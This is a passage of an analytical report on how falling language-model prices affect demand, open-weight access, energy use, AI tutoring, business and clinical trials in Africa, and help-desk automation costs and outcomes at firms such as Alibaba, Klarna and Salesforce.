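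Setting up a system can also cost more than running it. MIT FutureTech's *What Model Releases Do and Don’t Tell Us*, an account of a workshop for economists, reports that the large fixed costs of AI drive firms' decisions to automate. Zhang and colleagues explain that even switching models is expensive, because a buyer has to test the new one on their own work and adapt their software to it. A large buyer may recover that expense within weeks, while a small one may never recover it. Cheaper tokens therefore benefit an organisation that handles millions of requests more than one that handles a few hundred.

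### Price elasticity and the Jevons paradox

Economists describe the response to a price change by its price elasticity, the percentage by which use rises when the price falls by one percent. If the elasticity e is the same at every price, the amount of use N depends on the price P as follows:

N = A × P^(−e)

Here A stands for everything else that affects demand, such as how good the models are and how many people know about them. The effect of a tenfold price fall depends heavily on e:

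| Elasticity | Use | Total spending |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.2 times as much | Falls by 68% |
| 1 | 10 times as much | Unchanged |
| 1.5 | 32 times as much | 3.2 times as much |

The elasticity of demand for a language model depends partly on the model's share of the cost of the activity it is used for. If the model makes up 5% of that cost, a 1% fall in its price lowers the total by only 0.05%. Suppose demand for the activity itself has an elasticity of 2. A tenfold fall in the model's price then raises the activity by about 10%. If the model's share is 80%, the same fall raises the activity nearly 13-fold. Language models therefore have no single elasticity, and an average over all users is a poor guide to a particular use such as translation or fraud.

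In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons observed that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's coal consumption. Each engine needed less coal for the same work, but steam power became so much cheaper that people used far more of it. This effect, in which using a resource more efficiently increases total consumption of it, is called the Jevons paradox. For language models, the resource is computing power. The economist Torsten Slok has applied the idea to call centers. Demirer and colleagues show that if prices match costs, the paradox requires a price elasticity of demand above 1. Below that, use still grows, but too little to offset the fall in cost per unit, so total consumption of the resource goes down.

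The claim about benefit and harm holds even without the paradox. With an elasticity of 0.5, a tenfold price fall reduces users' total spending but more than triples the amount of text they produce. If the harm rate stays the same, harmful text grows by the same factor.

Real demand changes less smoothly than the formula implies. A spammer who earns a hundredth of a cent per message may send none when each costs two hundredths, but millions once the cost falls below one hundredth. Such a user's volume changes mainly when a price cut makes sending profitable.

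### What the estimates measure

Most estimates use data from OpenRouter, which publishes prices and token counts for hundreds of models. In *State of AI*, Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025), who work at OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, analyzed more than 100 trillion tokens. Models priced 10% lower were used only 0.5% to 0.7% more, an elasticity of about 0.05 to 0.07. At that rate, a tenfold price fall would raise use by less than a fifth.

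That figure is almost certainly too low as a measure of the effect of price. Expensive models tend to be better, which attracts users and hides how many they lose because of their price. Aubakirova and colleagues describe demand as relatively insensitive to price, but they don't try to establish cause and effect.

Zhang and colleagues compared models, adjusting for capability, speed, developer and several other features, and estimated an elasticity of about 0.7 for a typical model. To find price changes unrelated to quality, they also examined the Chinese company DeepSeek's low-priced launches in January 2025, but other companies barely changed their list prices in response. The same calculation gave similar results for other eight-week periods, so it reflected only the usual difference between cheap and expensive models.

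There is good reason to think 0.7 is also too low. A company facing an elasticity below 1 could raise its price, lose proportionally fewer sales and earn more, so it would have no reason to keep the price where it was. Zhang and colleagues estimated an elasticity of 0.87 (95% interval 0.36 to 1.49) from what happened after companies changed the price of a closed model. Calculations from profit margins and from the prices of models of different quality gave higher figures, up to about 2.

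Demirer and colleagues avoided much of the quality problem by using 32,539 daily observations to compare companies that host the same open-weight model at different prices. The estimated elasticity was 0.55 without adjusting for the model, 1.08 when comparing hosts of the same model, and 1.11 when also adjusting for lasting differences between hosts. The standard error of 0.22 implies a 95% interval of roughly 0.7 to 1.5, so the true figure could be above or below 1. Some of the response to price may be automatic, because OpenRouter's software can choose a host for the user, partly by price.

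These figures mainly show how buyers move between models or hosts. A host that lowers its price may gain customers from a competitor without increasing total use. Demirer and colleagues conclude that the elasticity of total use is substantially smaller than their estimates, and that the Jevons paradox is unlikely to operate in the short run. They leave open the possibility of a larger effect over several years, since firms need time to decide whether and how to use the technology.

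OpenRouter's growth shows why the long-run effect of lower prices is hard to measure. According to Zhang and colleagues, its volume rose from 12 billion tokens a week in February 2024 to 164 trillion in October 2026, almost 14,000-fold. The price for a given quality, falling 71% a year, dropped about 27-fold over that time. Attributing all the growth to price would give an elasticity of about 2.9, far above any of the careful estimates. But the marketplace also became better known, and models learned to do more. Agents also began to use many more tokens per task, so token volume can grow faster than the amount of finished work.

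Individual launches give some evidence that cheap models add new use. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 at nearly the top of the market, it mostly replaced its predecessor, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, released the same month, was cheap and fast but less capable. Demirer and colleagues found that total use grew roughly in step with use of Gemini 2.0 Flash, and that rival models did not visibly lose use. They had no comparison group, so other events could have caused the growth.

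Free access may also change what people use a model for. For most of the period that Aubakirova and colleagues studied, programming often made up more than 80% of xAI model use. The share of role-play and other uses grew in late November 2025, when some consumer applications offered an xAI model for free. The researchers think the free offer brought in many people who weren't developers. This roughly fits the access effect, though the applications also made the model easier to find and use.

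### Open-weight models as a route to access

Pilz and colleagues first assume that people can use only the models they train themselves. They then drop this assumption because developers can also sell access to a model or release its parameters. Developers who sell access can raise the price, block users or add safeguards, but they give up that control over anyone who downloads parameters they release. Open-weight models therefore affect both the price of a given level of performance and who can decide how people use it.

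In late 2026 the best open-weight models were several months behind the best closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how long open models took to match closed models' earlier scores. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. Epoch AI, using its own combined index, put the average lag since January 2026 at four months.

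The measured lag of open models depends on the tests used. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can tune a model to public questions, deliberately or not, so private tests may better predict performance on new tasks. *How far behind is open-source AI?* puts the lag at almost ten months for DeepSeek V3 in December 2024 but between two and three and a half months for more recent models.

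A model that is only months behind can also be considerably less capable. When Kimi K3.1 Pro came out in October, it scored 55 on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, just behind the leader, Claude Opus 5.5, at 58 (Willison, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, 2026). By 4 December it was 11 to 12 points behind the best closed models (EconoTimes, *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level*, 2026).

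Such a model is expensive to run at home, even if its parameters are free to download. Kimi K3.1 Pro has the same base as Kimi K3 (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*), which has 2.8 trillion parameters (Shen, 2026, *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*). At 4 bits each, they would take up 1,400 GB, which would require 30 GPUs with 48 GB of memory each, before counting the key-value cache. At the rent assumed earlier of 50 cents an hour per GPU, this would cost $15 an hour, or about $11,000 a month.

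Moonshot charges $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens for the same model. Counting output alone, someone renting the 30 GPUs would have to generate more than a billion tokens a month to break even, if the GPUs could produce them that fast. For most people, it is more practical to pay a company that hosts a large open-weight model than to run one themselves. Only much smaller models can realistically run on a person's own GPU, though they may be enough for a task with a low performance ceiling.

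Competition between hosts keeps prices down. Demirer and colleagues found 14 open-weight models that at least ten companies offered, and calculated that open-weight models cost nearly 90% less than closed models with the same test scores. The discount can be much smaller for the most capable models. Kimi K3.1 Pro, for example, launched at half the price of Claude Opus 5.5.

Most buyers did not choose open-weight models even at a 90% discount. These models' share of tokens on OpenRouter rose from about 25% in January 2025 to 45% in August, then fell back to 25% by December as buyers took up closed models from xAI. Demirer and colleagues suggest that test scores may not capture real differences in quality, or that buyers worry about privacy, support and unfamiliar brands. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that open-weight models will gain share mainly in repetitive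 automation, where a buyer can check once that a cheap model is good enough and then run it many times.

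## Who gains from cheaper models

In most trials of language models, researchers give one group free access to a model and compare it with a group that has none. These trials test whether people are better off with a model, but not whether a lower price brings in people who could not afford one before. Their results also help to show what else people need to benefit from a cheap model.

### Free access and actual use

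OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT has over 900 million weekly users, according to company figures cited in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026). Users of college age send nearly half of its messages. ChatGPT has a free version, so many users probably pay nothing. But the total doesn't show how many wouldn't use it if they had to pay, or how many live in poor countries.

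Making a model free doesn't guarantee that people will use it. ChatGPT had been free for about half a year when researchers began recruiting 640 small business owners in Kenya for a trial in 2023. They recruited through Facebook advertisements, so all the owners were online, and the median owner had a college degree. Even so, 80% had never used ChatGPT or a similar tool, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*.

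Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026), a report on a school trial in Sierra Leone, notes that voluntary take-up of new educational tools often stays at around 5%. In the trial, teachers brought Google's Gemini model into their lessons, and 69% of pupils used it for at least 12 hours. The pupils paid nothing, but someone had to provide the devices, train the teachers and set aside the time.

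### Tutoring in Nigeria and Sierra Leone

One-to-one tutoring works well but costs more than most school systems can afford. In a World Bank study, *From Chalkboards to Chatbots*, De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues (2025) tested a cheaper substitute. They invited pupils aged about 15 at nine public schools in Benin City, Nigeria, to apply for an after-school English programme, and chose participants from the applicants by lottery. Those chosen could attend twelve 90-minute sessions over six weeks in 2024. They worked in pairs with Microsoft Copilot, a free chatbot that then ran on GPT-4. Teachers kept the pupils on task and gave them opening prompts designed to make the chatbot explain things instead of just giving answers.

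Pupils who won a place scored 0.24 standard deviations higher in English than those who didn't. A gain of that size would move a pupil from the middle of the class to about the 59th percentile. On the schools' regular English exam, which covered the whole year, the gain was 0.21. The median effect in trials of education programmes in low- and middle-income countries is 0.10.

The control group had no extra lessons, so part of the gain may come from up to 18 more hours of English with a teacher in the room. De Simone and colleagues think this part is small, because tutoring in large groups usually achieves little. Also, 36% of the winners and 50% of the losers missed the final test. The effect stayed positive when the researchers allowed for this, but leaving out one large school cut the gain in the total score from 0.31 to 0.16.

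The programme cost about $48 per pupil, although the model was free. Nearly a third of that went on developing the lesson content, and adding one more pupil would have cost about $9. Using a free general-purpose model did save money, because older tutoring software often has a per-pupil fee and needs a large bank of questions. But since the model was already free, such a programme would save nothing more if models became cheaper to run.

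The trial in Sierra Leone avoided the problem of extra lessons. Google and Fab AI randomly divided 48 mathematics classes, with 1,763 pupils, into two equal groups. For eight weeks, one group used Gemini in two of its four weekly mathematics periods, while the other had ordinary lessons for the same number of hours. Teachers in both groups received the same training. Google was testing its own product, but an outside company, Oxford MeasurEd, wrote and ran the tests.

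The classes with Gemini gained 0.258 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from 0.027 to 0.488. Pupils who were already good at mathematics gained more. The estimated effect grew by 0.195 for each standard deviation in a pupil's first score, so a pupil one standard deviation above the average gained about 0.45, and a pupil one below gained about 0.06. In Nigeria, too, pupils with better earlier marks and from better-off homes gained more, although weaker and poorer pupils also improved.

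How students use the model matters as well. Contractor and Reyes gave 211 American undergraduates 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay, and allowed half to use AI. That half scored 7.2 percentage points higher on a test immediately afterwards, and 3.9 points higher a week later, when nobody could use AI. Students who had the model explain things kept their gains. Those who had it write for them handed in better essays on the day, but lost that advantage when they wrote unaided a week later. The students chose how to use the model, so the two kinds of user may have differed in other ways.

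### Advice for businesses and clinics

Unlike the pupils in Nigeria and Sierra Leone, who had a teacher to guide them, the Kenyan business owners had to judge the model's advice alone. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) gave half of the 640 owners unlimited free use of a GPT-4 adviser over WhatsApp, and the other half a standard business guide. On average, the adviser made no measurable difference to revenue and profit. The estimate was a gain of 0.05 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from −0.06 to 0.16.

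Owners whose businesses had been doing worse than the median before the trial did nearly 10% worse with the adviser, while those above the median did about 15% better. The evidence for the gain is weaker, since its interval includes zero.

The researchers changed their explanation of this split. In their 2024 draft, they suggested that weaker owners had asked for help with harder problems. In the published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, they concluded that the split came from which advice the owners acted on, not from the questions they asked or the advice they received. In 2026 Otis and colleagues wrote that weaker owners had followed generic or misleading advice because they lacked the judgment to filter it out. The adviser cost a few dollars per owner, while most business training costs hundreds. An even lower price would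 not have helped the owners who lost money by following its advice.

In Kenya, clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma, often provide primary care in place of doctors. A tool called AI Consult reads their notes during a visit and warns of likely mistakes. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), a team from the clinic chain Penda Health, OpenAI and Nairobi County, compared 39,849 visits with and without it. Visits with the tool had 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, according to Devex's *Africa's AI health moment is here*.

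*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) then reported a randomized trial with 103 clinical officers and 9,691 patients at 16 of the chain's clinics. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose officer had the tool and 2.0% of the others. The two groups were unevenly spread across the clinics. After adjustment for clinic and officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The trial therefore didn't establish that patients recovered better with the tool, though it couldn't rule out a modest benefit.

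Officers with the tool did write better notes and more appropriate treatment plans. But they often disregarded its warnings. Experts reviewed 1,000 of the most serious warnings and judged 92% of the advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, but officers had followed it fully in only a fifth of cases. The model cost 4 cents per patient. In an analysis the researchers had not planned in advance, spending on antibiotics was 15 cents per patient lower with the tool, which would more than cover the cost of the model.

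*Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings* (Rutunda, Williams and colleagues, 2026) compared models with local doctors and nurses in Rwanda on questions from community health workers. Experts scored answers to 506 questions on a five-point scale. In English, the best model, Gemini-2, averaged 4.56, 0.83 points more than the doctors. A model's answer cost less than half a cent, while a nurse's cost $3.80, though consulting rates probably inflated that figure. The experts saw only written answers to single questions, so it isn't known whether patients would have done better with the models' answers.

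Checking the answers would cost far more than producing them. Rutunda and colleagues paid their experts $9.17 per assessment. If a check cost a tenth of that, and each of Rwanda's roughly 60,000 community health workers asked one question every working day, the checks would cost over $13 million a year. At the prices in the study, the model would cost about $60,000, less than half a percent of the total, so a health service that checked every answer would save very little even if the model were free.

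### Researchers and private users

Researchers have a more direct interest in cheaper models, because computing is a large part of the cost of their experiments. For *Surveying (Dis)Parities and Concerns of Compute Hungry NLP Research*, Lee, Puerto and colleagues (2023) surveyed 312 researchers in natural language processing in July 2021. Of the 229 who said how many GPUs they could use, 62% had fewer than eight. Fifteen people had access to 86% of the GPUs reported. In the year before the survey, 57% of the respondents had been unable to run an important experiment because they lacked computing power, and 76% said that smaller versions of large models would help their work.

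Anyone in the field could answer the survey, but nobody from Africa did. It also predates most of today's open-weight models. Compression has since made it cheaper to study an existing model. For example, Frantar and colleagues fitted a model the size of GPT-3 onto a single GPU. Training a large model from scratch still requires far more hardware than most of these researchers had.

Private users can run small models on machines they already own. At 4 bits per parameter, a model with eight billion parameters takes up 4 GB, which fits in the memory of an ordinary laptop. One with three billion takes up 1.5 GB, which fits in the memory of a recent phone. Speed depends mainly on how fast the device reads its memory, because it has to read the whole model for each token it writes. A laptop that reads 100 GB a second can therefore write at most 25 tokens a second with a 4 GB model, which is faster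 than most people read.

Pruning helps too, but it reduces accuracy. When Usama and Jung removed half the layers of a seven-billion-parameter model, its peak memory use fell by 42% and it generated text 84% faster. They measured this on a data-centre GPU, so the gains on a laptop may differ.

Running a model locally protects private data because the text doesn't have to leave the device. When someone uses a hosted model, the provider's computers receive the prompt, and the provider may store it, read it or lose it to a hacker. In Sierra Leone, for example, Google and Fab AI recorded and analysed all 113,344 messages between pupils and Gemini, with the consent of parents and pupils and after software had removed personal details. A local model also works without an internet connection.

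This protection doesn't help if someone steals the device or infects it with spyware, or if the program around the model sends text elsewhere, for instance to search the web. The user is also limited to a small model, though that may be enough for sorting private letters or summarising medical notes.

### Energy per request and in total

Three-quarters of the researchers whom Lee and colleagues surveyed in 2021 named the energy used in training as a pressing environmental problem, while only a fifth named inference. By 2024, inference accounted for an estimated 60–70% of AI's electricity use, according to *Photons = Tokens* (Litowitz, Polson and Sokolov, 2026).

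They cite measurements of 0.0001 to 0.002 watt-hours per output token, depending on the size of the model. A 500-token answer would use between 0.05 and 1 watt-hour. At their middle figure of 0.0005 watt-hours per token, it would use 0.25 watt-hours, as much as a 10-watt bulb uses in a minute and a half. At the same rate, a reasoning model that writes 10,000 tokens before it answers would use 5 watt-hours on those tokens.

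Even so, AI's total electricity use is rising. Litowitz and colleagues report that AI used 53 to 76 terawatt-hours in the United States in 2024, about 1.6% of the country's generation. Projections for 2028 range from 165 to 326 terawatt-hours, with the upper figure equal to about 7% of generation.

One possible explanation is the rebound argument, the Jevons paradox applied to AI, which Allaway (2026) sets out in *Sustainability*, a lecture at the University of Edinburgh. Litowitz and colleagues go further, claiming that each tenfold fall in cost expands the market more than tenfold. They give DeepSeek's cheap model of January 2025 as an example but don't measure how much demand it added. Their claim implies a price elasticity above 1, which the OpenRouter data don't establish.

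Energy use can rebound at a lower elasticity, however, because prices can fall faster than energy use per token. As Litowitz and colleagues point out, competition between providers lowers the price without saving any electricity. Suppose the price falls tenfold while the energy per token falls only fourfold. Total energy then rises if use grows more than fourfold, which requires an elasticity of only about 0.6:

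log 4 ÷ log 10 ≈ 0.6

With an elasticity of 0.7, use would grow fivefold and energy consumption would rise by a quarter. If the price and the energy per token both fell tenfold, total energy consumption would halve at the same elasticity. A price war is therefore more likely to raise energy use than an equally large price cut from better engineering.

It is harder to say how much of the growth comes from cheaper text. Litowitz and colleagues estimate that the world used about a trillion tokens a day in mid-2024. At 0.0005 watt-hours per token, that is about 0.18 terawatt-hours a year, less than 0.3% of the electricity attributed to AI in the United States alone. Either the token estimates are far too low, or most of the electricity was used for something else, such as training or other kinds of AI. Until someone explains that gap, the rise in total consumption is weak evidence that cheaper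 language models cause a rebound.

### What limits the gains when the model is nearly free

A free model is useless to someone without a device, electricity or an internet connection. De Simone and colleagues could choose only schools with computer labs, and even there the power and the internet often failed. Their results therefore provide little evidence about schools without such equipment, which are likely to be poorer. A small model that runs offline would remove the need for a connection, but students would still need a computer.

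Answers can cost more and be worse in some languages. Models in the Rwandan study used an average of 1,173 tokens per response in Kinyarwanda, the country's main language, and 905 in English, which made a Kinyarwanda answer about a quarter more expensive. Four of the five models scored 0.15 points lower in Kinyarwanda but still did better than the clinicians. The fifth, a medical model called Meditron, produced nothing usable. The models would probably do worse in everyday use, because nurses had first removed 1,534 of the 7,143 questions for poor quality and linguists had corrected the transcripts of the rest.

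Skills are the hardest of the three to supply cheaply. In Nigeria, many pupils struggled at first to create accounts, and the first days of the programme seemed to teach them little. For some of the poorer pupils, the programme was one of their first experiences with a computer. Google and Fab AI suspect that low motivation and poor reading and digital skills held back the weaker pupils in Sierra Leone, and they don't expect more capable models to close that gap on their own.

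Voice-based tools may help people who read poorly. Innovations for Poverty Action's *Leveraging Voice-Based Digital Learning and Generative AI* describes a trial with 1,200 business owners in Tanzania that offers training and a chatbot by voice. For the very poorest, it is unclear whether money would do more good than a model. *What 21,000 WhatsApp messages reveal about AI utility in extreme poverty contexts* describes a plan to compare people who receive cash with people who receive cash and a chatbot.

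## How language models take over help-desk work

Most of a help desk's cost is staff time. A language model can save some of that time by helping staff deal with each customer faster (assistance) or by settling requests without staff (replacement). Many companies do both at once, and their announcements often don't clearly distinguish the two.

### One request from start to finish

Suppose a customer tells her bank that the money she added to her account has disappeared again. An automated help desk has to work out what she is asking, look up her records, answer or act, check the result and, if necessary, pass her to a person.

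Intent detection, or working out what a customer wants, used to be a job for BERT-type models. Casanueva, Temčinas and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient Intent Detection with Dual Sentence Encoders*, compiled 13,083 bank queries and sorted them into 77 intents. A fully trained BERT model got 93.7% of its test queries right, so it misread about one in 16. Some intents are easy to confuse, such as a payment that the bank reversed and one that never went through. Casanueva and colleagues call a wrong intent the first point of failure, since everything that follows then answers the wrong question. This step already needed little computing power in 2020, when a much smaller model scored 93.0% and handled 58 sentences a second on an ordinary processor, compared with BERT's 2.4.

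Newer systems use a generative model, which can ask a question when a request is unclear. *Helping Customers in Distress* (2026) describes such an agent, which improved accuracy by up to 30.6% over an older classifier, though the test cases were invented. Most people who phone Virgin Media O2, a British broadband and mobile company, now say why they are calling, and software sends them to a suitable adviser. The company credits AI with helping to avoid over a million call transfers, but it also simplified its teams, which would have reduced transfers anyway.

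Next, the system looks up the customer's transactions and the bank's rules on reversed payments. It may find the wrong transaction or an outdated rule, and the model will then write a fluent answer based on wrong facts. Even with the right records, the model may invent a deadline or promise money that the bank doesn't owe. If the system can also take actions, such as repeating the payment, a mistake does more damage because someone has to undo it.

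A second program can check the draft before the customer sees it. In *Helping Customers in Distress*, the safety checks were 96–98% accurate. A model that graded whole conversations agreed with human raters 76–92% of the time on objective points, but only about 60% of the time on qualities such as empathy and frustration. Automatic checks are therefore more likely to miss a customer's anger than a broken rule.

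The last step is handing over the cases that need a person. The same agent achieved over 90% on both recall (the share of necessary handovers that it made) and precision (the share of its handovers that were necessary). If 20 customers in 100 need a person, a system with 90% recall and 90% precision hands over 18 of them and leaves the other two without the help they need. It also hands over two customers who don't need a person, which wastes an adviser's time.

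Errors also add up across these steps. If intent detection, lookup and reply each succeed 95% of the time, about one in seven customer contacts goes wrong before the check. A check that catches 90% of these errors still leaves 1.4% of all contacts with a wrong answer or action.

### What a contact costs

If a model tries every contact first and staff deal with those it can't settle, the average cost per contact is:

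C = m + (1 − r)h

Here m is the cost of running the model for one contact, and h is the cost of having a person handle one. The resolution rate r is the share of contacts settled without a human worker.

Take h as $6 and r as 50%. A contact that uses 40,000 input tokens and 2,000 output tokens costs 10 cents at Claude Sonnet 5's prices, so C is $3.10, and $3.00 of that pays for staff. The table shows what happens when the model gets cheaper or better:

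| Model | Model's cost per contact | Resolution rate | Average cost per contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $0.10 | 50% | $3.10 |
| Ten times cheaper | $0.01 | 50% | $3.01 |
| More capable, same price | $0.10 | 60% | $2.50 |
| Much more capable, ten times the price | $1.00 | 70% | $2.80 |

Even a free model would save only 10 cents, about as much as the company would save by raising the resolution rate by 1.7 percentage points. GPT-5.6 Luna could process the same number of tokens for about one cent, but the saving would disappear if it resolved 48.5% of contacts instead of 50%. A model that costs ten times as much as the current one would pay for itself if it raised the resolution rate by more than 15 points.

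Lower prices therefore matter to a help desk mainly through the performance effect, because they make a more capable model affordable.

The model's price matters more where labour is cheap. Rogelberg, in *The AI boom hasn’t stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor*, puts call center pay in the Philippines at about $243 to $1,948 a month, compared with an average of $2,866 in the United States. If the model tries every contact first and settles half, and humans handle the rest at $1 each, cutting the model's cost from 10 cents to 1 cent per contact lowers the average cost per contact from 60 cents to 51, a saving of 15%. When a human contact costs $6, the same cut saves 3%.

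The formula overstates the savings from automation because it uses the average cost for the contacts left to staff. Models settle the easy contacts first, so the remaining ones cost more than average. Suppose the easy half of contacts costs $4 each and the hard half $8. If the model settles the easy half, C is $4.10 instead of the $3.10 given by the formula, and the company saves 32% instead of 48%.

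Wrong answers cost money too. If a share w of contacts ends in an error that nobody catches, and each error costs L to fix, the company pays an average of w × L per contact. With the 1.4% error rate from the example above and $50 per error, that comes to 70 cents, seven times the cost of running the model. A cheaper model that makes more mistakes can easily cost more overall.

Monitoring has to go into m as well. *Selling in the Wild* (2026), a field trial of an AI sales agent called Javo, counts both inference and monitoring as the cost of an AI conversation. It calculates a person's cost per conversation by dividing their full hourly cost by the number of conversations they handle per hour. The trial compares Javo, which tells visitors that it is an AI, with each website's own live-chat staff. It allows Javo up to a tenth fewer sales among visitors who start a conversation, on the argument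 that a site would accept slightly fewer sales from a much cheaper agent.

### What vendors charge

Many companies buy a finished service instead of building their own. Intercom, a customer service software company, launched its Fin agent in 2023 at 99 cents per resolution. If Fin resolved half of contacts, the buyer would pay about 50 cents per contact for the software and $3 for staff, so C would be about $3.50. Salesforce launched Agentforce in 2024 at $2 per conversation, whether or not the agent solved the problem. At the same resolution rate, C would be $5.

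In the example above, the model costs 10 cents per contact and settles half of contacts, so its running cost is 20 cents per resolution. A price of 99 cents is about five times that. The difference has to cover the surrounding software, customer support, sales and any profit. When tokens get cheaper, the vendor gains first, and the buyer's costs fall only if competition forces the vendor to pass on the saving.

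Buyers also need to know what counts as a resolution. Intercom counts a conversation as resolved if the customer leaves without asking for more help, which includes customers who gave up or believed a wrong answer as well as those who got the help they needed. Repeat contacts are a better measure because they show whether customers had to come back with the same problem.

### Models that assist staff

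The best-known study of assistance, *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025), covers 5,172 customer support agents at a company that sells business software. A GPT-based assistant suggested replies during conversations, and the human agents decided what to send. The company introduced the tool in stages, so the researchers could compare agents who had it with those still waiting for it.

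Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more issues per hour on average. Less experienced and less skilled agents improved in speed and quality. The most experienced and skilled gained a little speed, but the quality of their work fell slightly. In a 2023 version of the paper, Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated the average gain at 14% and the gain for novice and low-skilled agents at 34%. Less skilled agents probably gained more because the assistant passed on methods that the best agents already knew.

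A language model that only assists help-desk agents can still reduce the number of staff a company needs. If each agent resolves 15% more issues per hour, the same number of issues takes 13% fewer hours. If a contact costs $6, that saves 78 cents. The company can then choose whether to use the saving to cut jobs, shorten queues or answer more customers.

*Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a better-designed test of a similar tool at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba. The company randomly gave 2,895 of 5,940 recently hired support agents an assistant that suggested what a customer's problem was and how to solve it. Over four weeks in early 2024, access to the tool cut the time to identify the problem by 7.9% but shortened whole chats by only 1.1%. Ratings rose by 0.04 points on a five-point scale. The share of customers who came back with the same problem within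 three days didn't measurably change.

These effects were small partly because agents used a suggestion from the tool in only about a fifth of chats, and 18% of those with access never used one. Ni and colleagues estimate that using the tool in every chat would shorten chats by 4.1% and raise ratings by 0.18 points. The tool also had less room to help because agents were handling short, fairly standard chats about returns and refunds, and they already had a searchable library of replies.

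Ni and colleagues also found a clearer drawback for good agents. The fifth of agents with the best previous ratings got worse ratings with the tool, and more of their customers contacted support again. When these agents used it, they spent longer away in other chats and kept customers waiting. The researchers suspect that the tool disrupted a routine that had worked well. Companies that judge such a tool by its average effect would miss the decline among their best agents.

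Assistance can save the most time when the slow part of the job is clicking through software. Advisers at L'Oréal used to go through about 15 screens over 10 minutes to issue a discount code, and now they type a request. The company's AI tools cut handling time by 64%, according to PYMNTS's *L’Oréal Cuts Customer Service Time 64% With AI* (2026). If handling time made up the whole cost of a $6 contact, a 64% cut would lower that cost to $2.16, less than the $3.10 that replacement achieved in the example above. Few help desks will have that much clicking to remove.

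AI assistance can also create work. EconoTimes' *Virgin Media O2 Begins Gradual AI Voice Agent Rollout for Broadband Calls* cites interviews with two workers. One, in credit card support, said AI gave her more time for each customer. The other, at a telecom company in Cardiff, writes her own notes when the AI's contain errors.

### An AI agent under human supervision

In August 2024 Alibaba went further and let an AI agent deal with customers itself. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) covers 680,676 chats and 647 workers, whom the company randomly assigned to work with or without the agent. Only 5.8% of the chats were about problems standard enough for the agent. Workers with the agent supervised it on these chats and handled all the others themselves. Monitoring software alerted them when it detected trouble, and they could also step in unprompted.

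The agent took on 11,069 chats. The table compares them with similar chats that people handled from start to finish:

| How the chat went | Share of the agent's chats | Length | Customers who came back within seven days | Rating (five-point scale) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent finished alone | 35.0% | −64.6% | No clear change | −0.86 |
| Software flagged a problem beyond the agent's ability | 44.1% | +19.1% | No clear change | No clear change |
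| Worker stepped in unprompted | 12.3% | +9.5% | −3.2 points (weak evidence) | −0.52 |
| Software flagged frustration or doubt | 8.6% | +40.8% | +6 points | −0.93 |

When the agent finished a chat alone, customers were no more likely to come back, but they gave much lower ratings. Wang and colleagues suspect that customers disliked how it communicated. Handover to a worker went well for technical problems but badly once customers were frustrated. By then the chat was usually far along, and the workers who took over replied more slowly, wrote less and offered fewer solutions.

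The agent may not have caused all of this damage. The researchers matched chats on 12 characteristics, such as the customer, the worker and the type of problem, but they couldn't match on how irritable a customer was. People who lose patience with a machine may be harder to satisfy anyway. The random comparison across all suitable chats avoids this problem, and it still shows ratings falling by 0.41 points.

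This agent would settle about 2% of all chats without a person, because it took on only the 5.8% that suited it and resolved 35% of those. A vendor could truthfully advertise the 35% as its resolution rate, but the cost formula uses the 2%. The trial did not save much on wages either, because Alibaba paid workers for each suitable chat whether they or the agent handled it.

The workers' other chats improved slightly. They were 1.8% shorter and rated 0.09 points higher, apparently because replacing workers in a few chats left them more attention for the rest. Across all chats, length fell by 3.2%, with no clear change in ratings or repeat contacts.

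Both Alibaba experiments took place in 2024, and current models can probably settle a larger share of requests. That improvement would come from the models being more capable, regardless of their price. The reactions of frustrated customers and tired workers may change more slowly.

### What companies announced and what happened next

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced in February 2024 that its AI assistant had handled two-thirds of its customer service chats in its first month and was doing the work of 700 full-time agents. Many reports have since described this as 700 dismissals, including Chum's *Klarna zwolniła 700 pracowników* ("Klarna dismissed 700 workers", 2026). The figure was an estimate of workload, and outside contractors had done much of that work, so it doesn't show that Klarna dismissed 700 of its own employees.

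In 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, acknowledged that too much emphasis on cost had lowered quality, and the company began recruiting people again. Chum reports that Klarna found it needed experts for complicated cases. Klarna kept using its assistant for routine cases, and later that year estimated that the assistant was doing the work of 853 agents.

Salesforce's chief executive, Marc Benioff, said in September 2025 that the company had cut 4,000 customer service roles because "I need less heads", as Rogelberg recounts. That took its support staff from about 9,000 to 5,000. Salesforce also said it had moved hundreds of people to other work and no longer needed to fill support vacancies, so fewer than 4,000 people lost their jobs. The company sells the kind of AI agent it credited with the cut, so it had a reason to present the cut as a success for AI.

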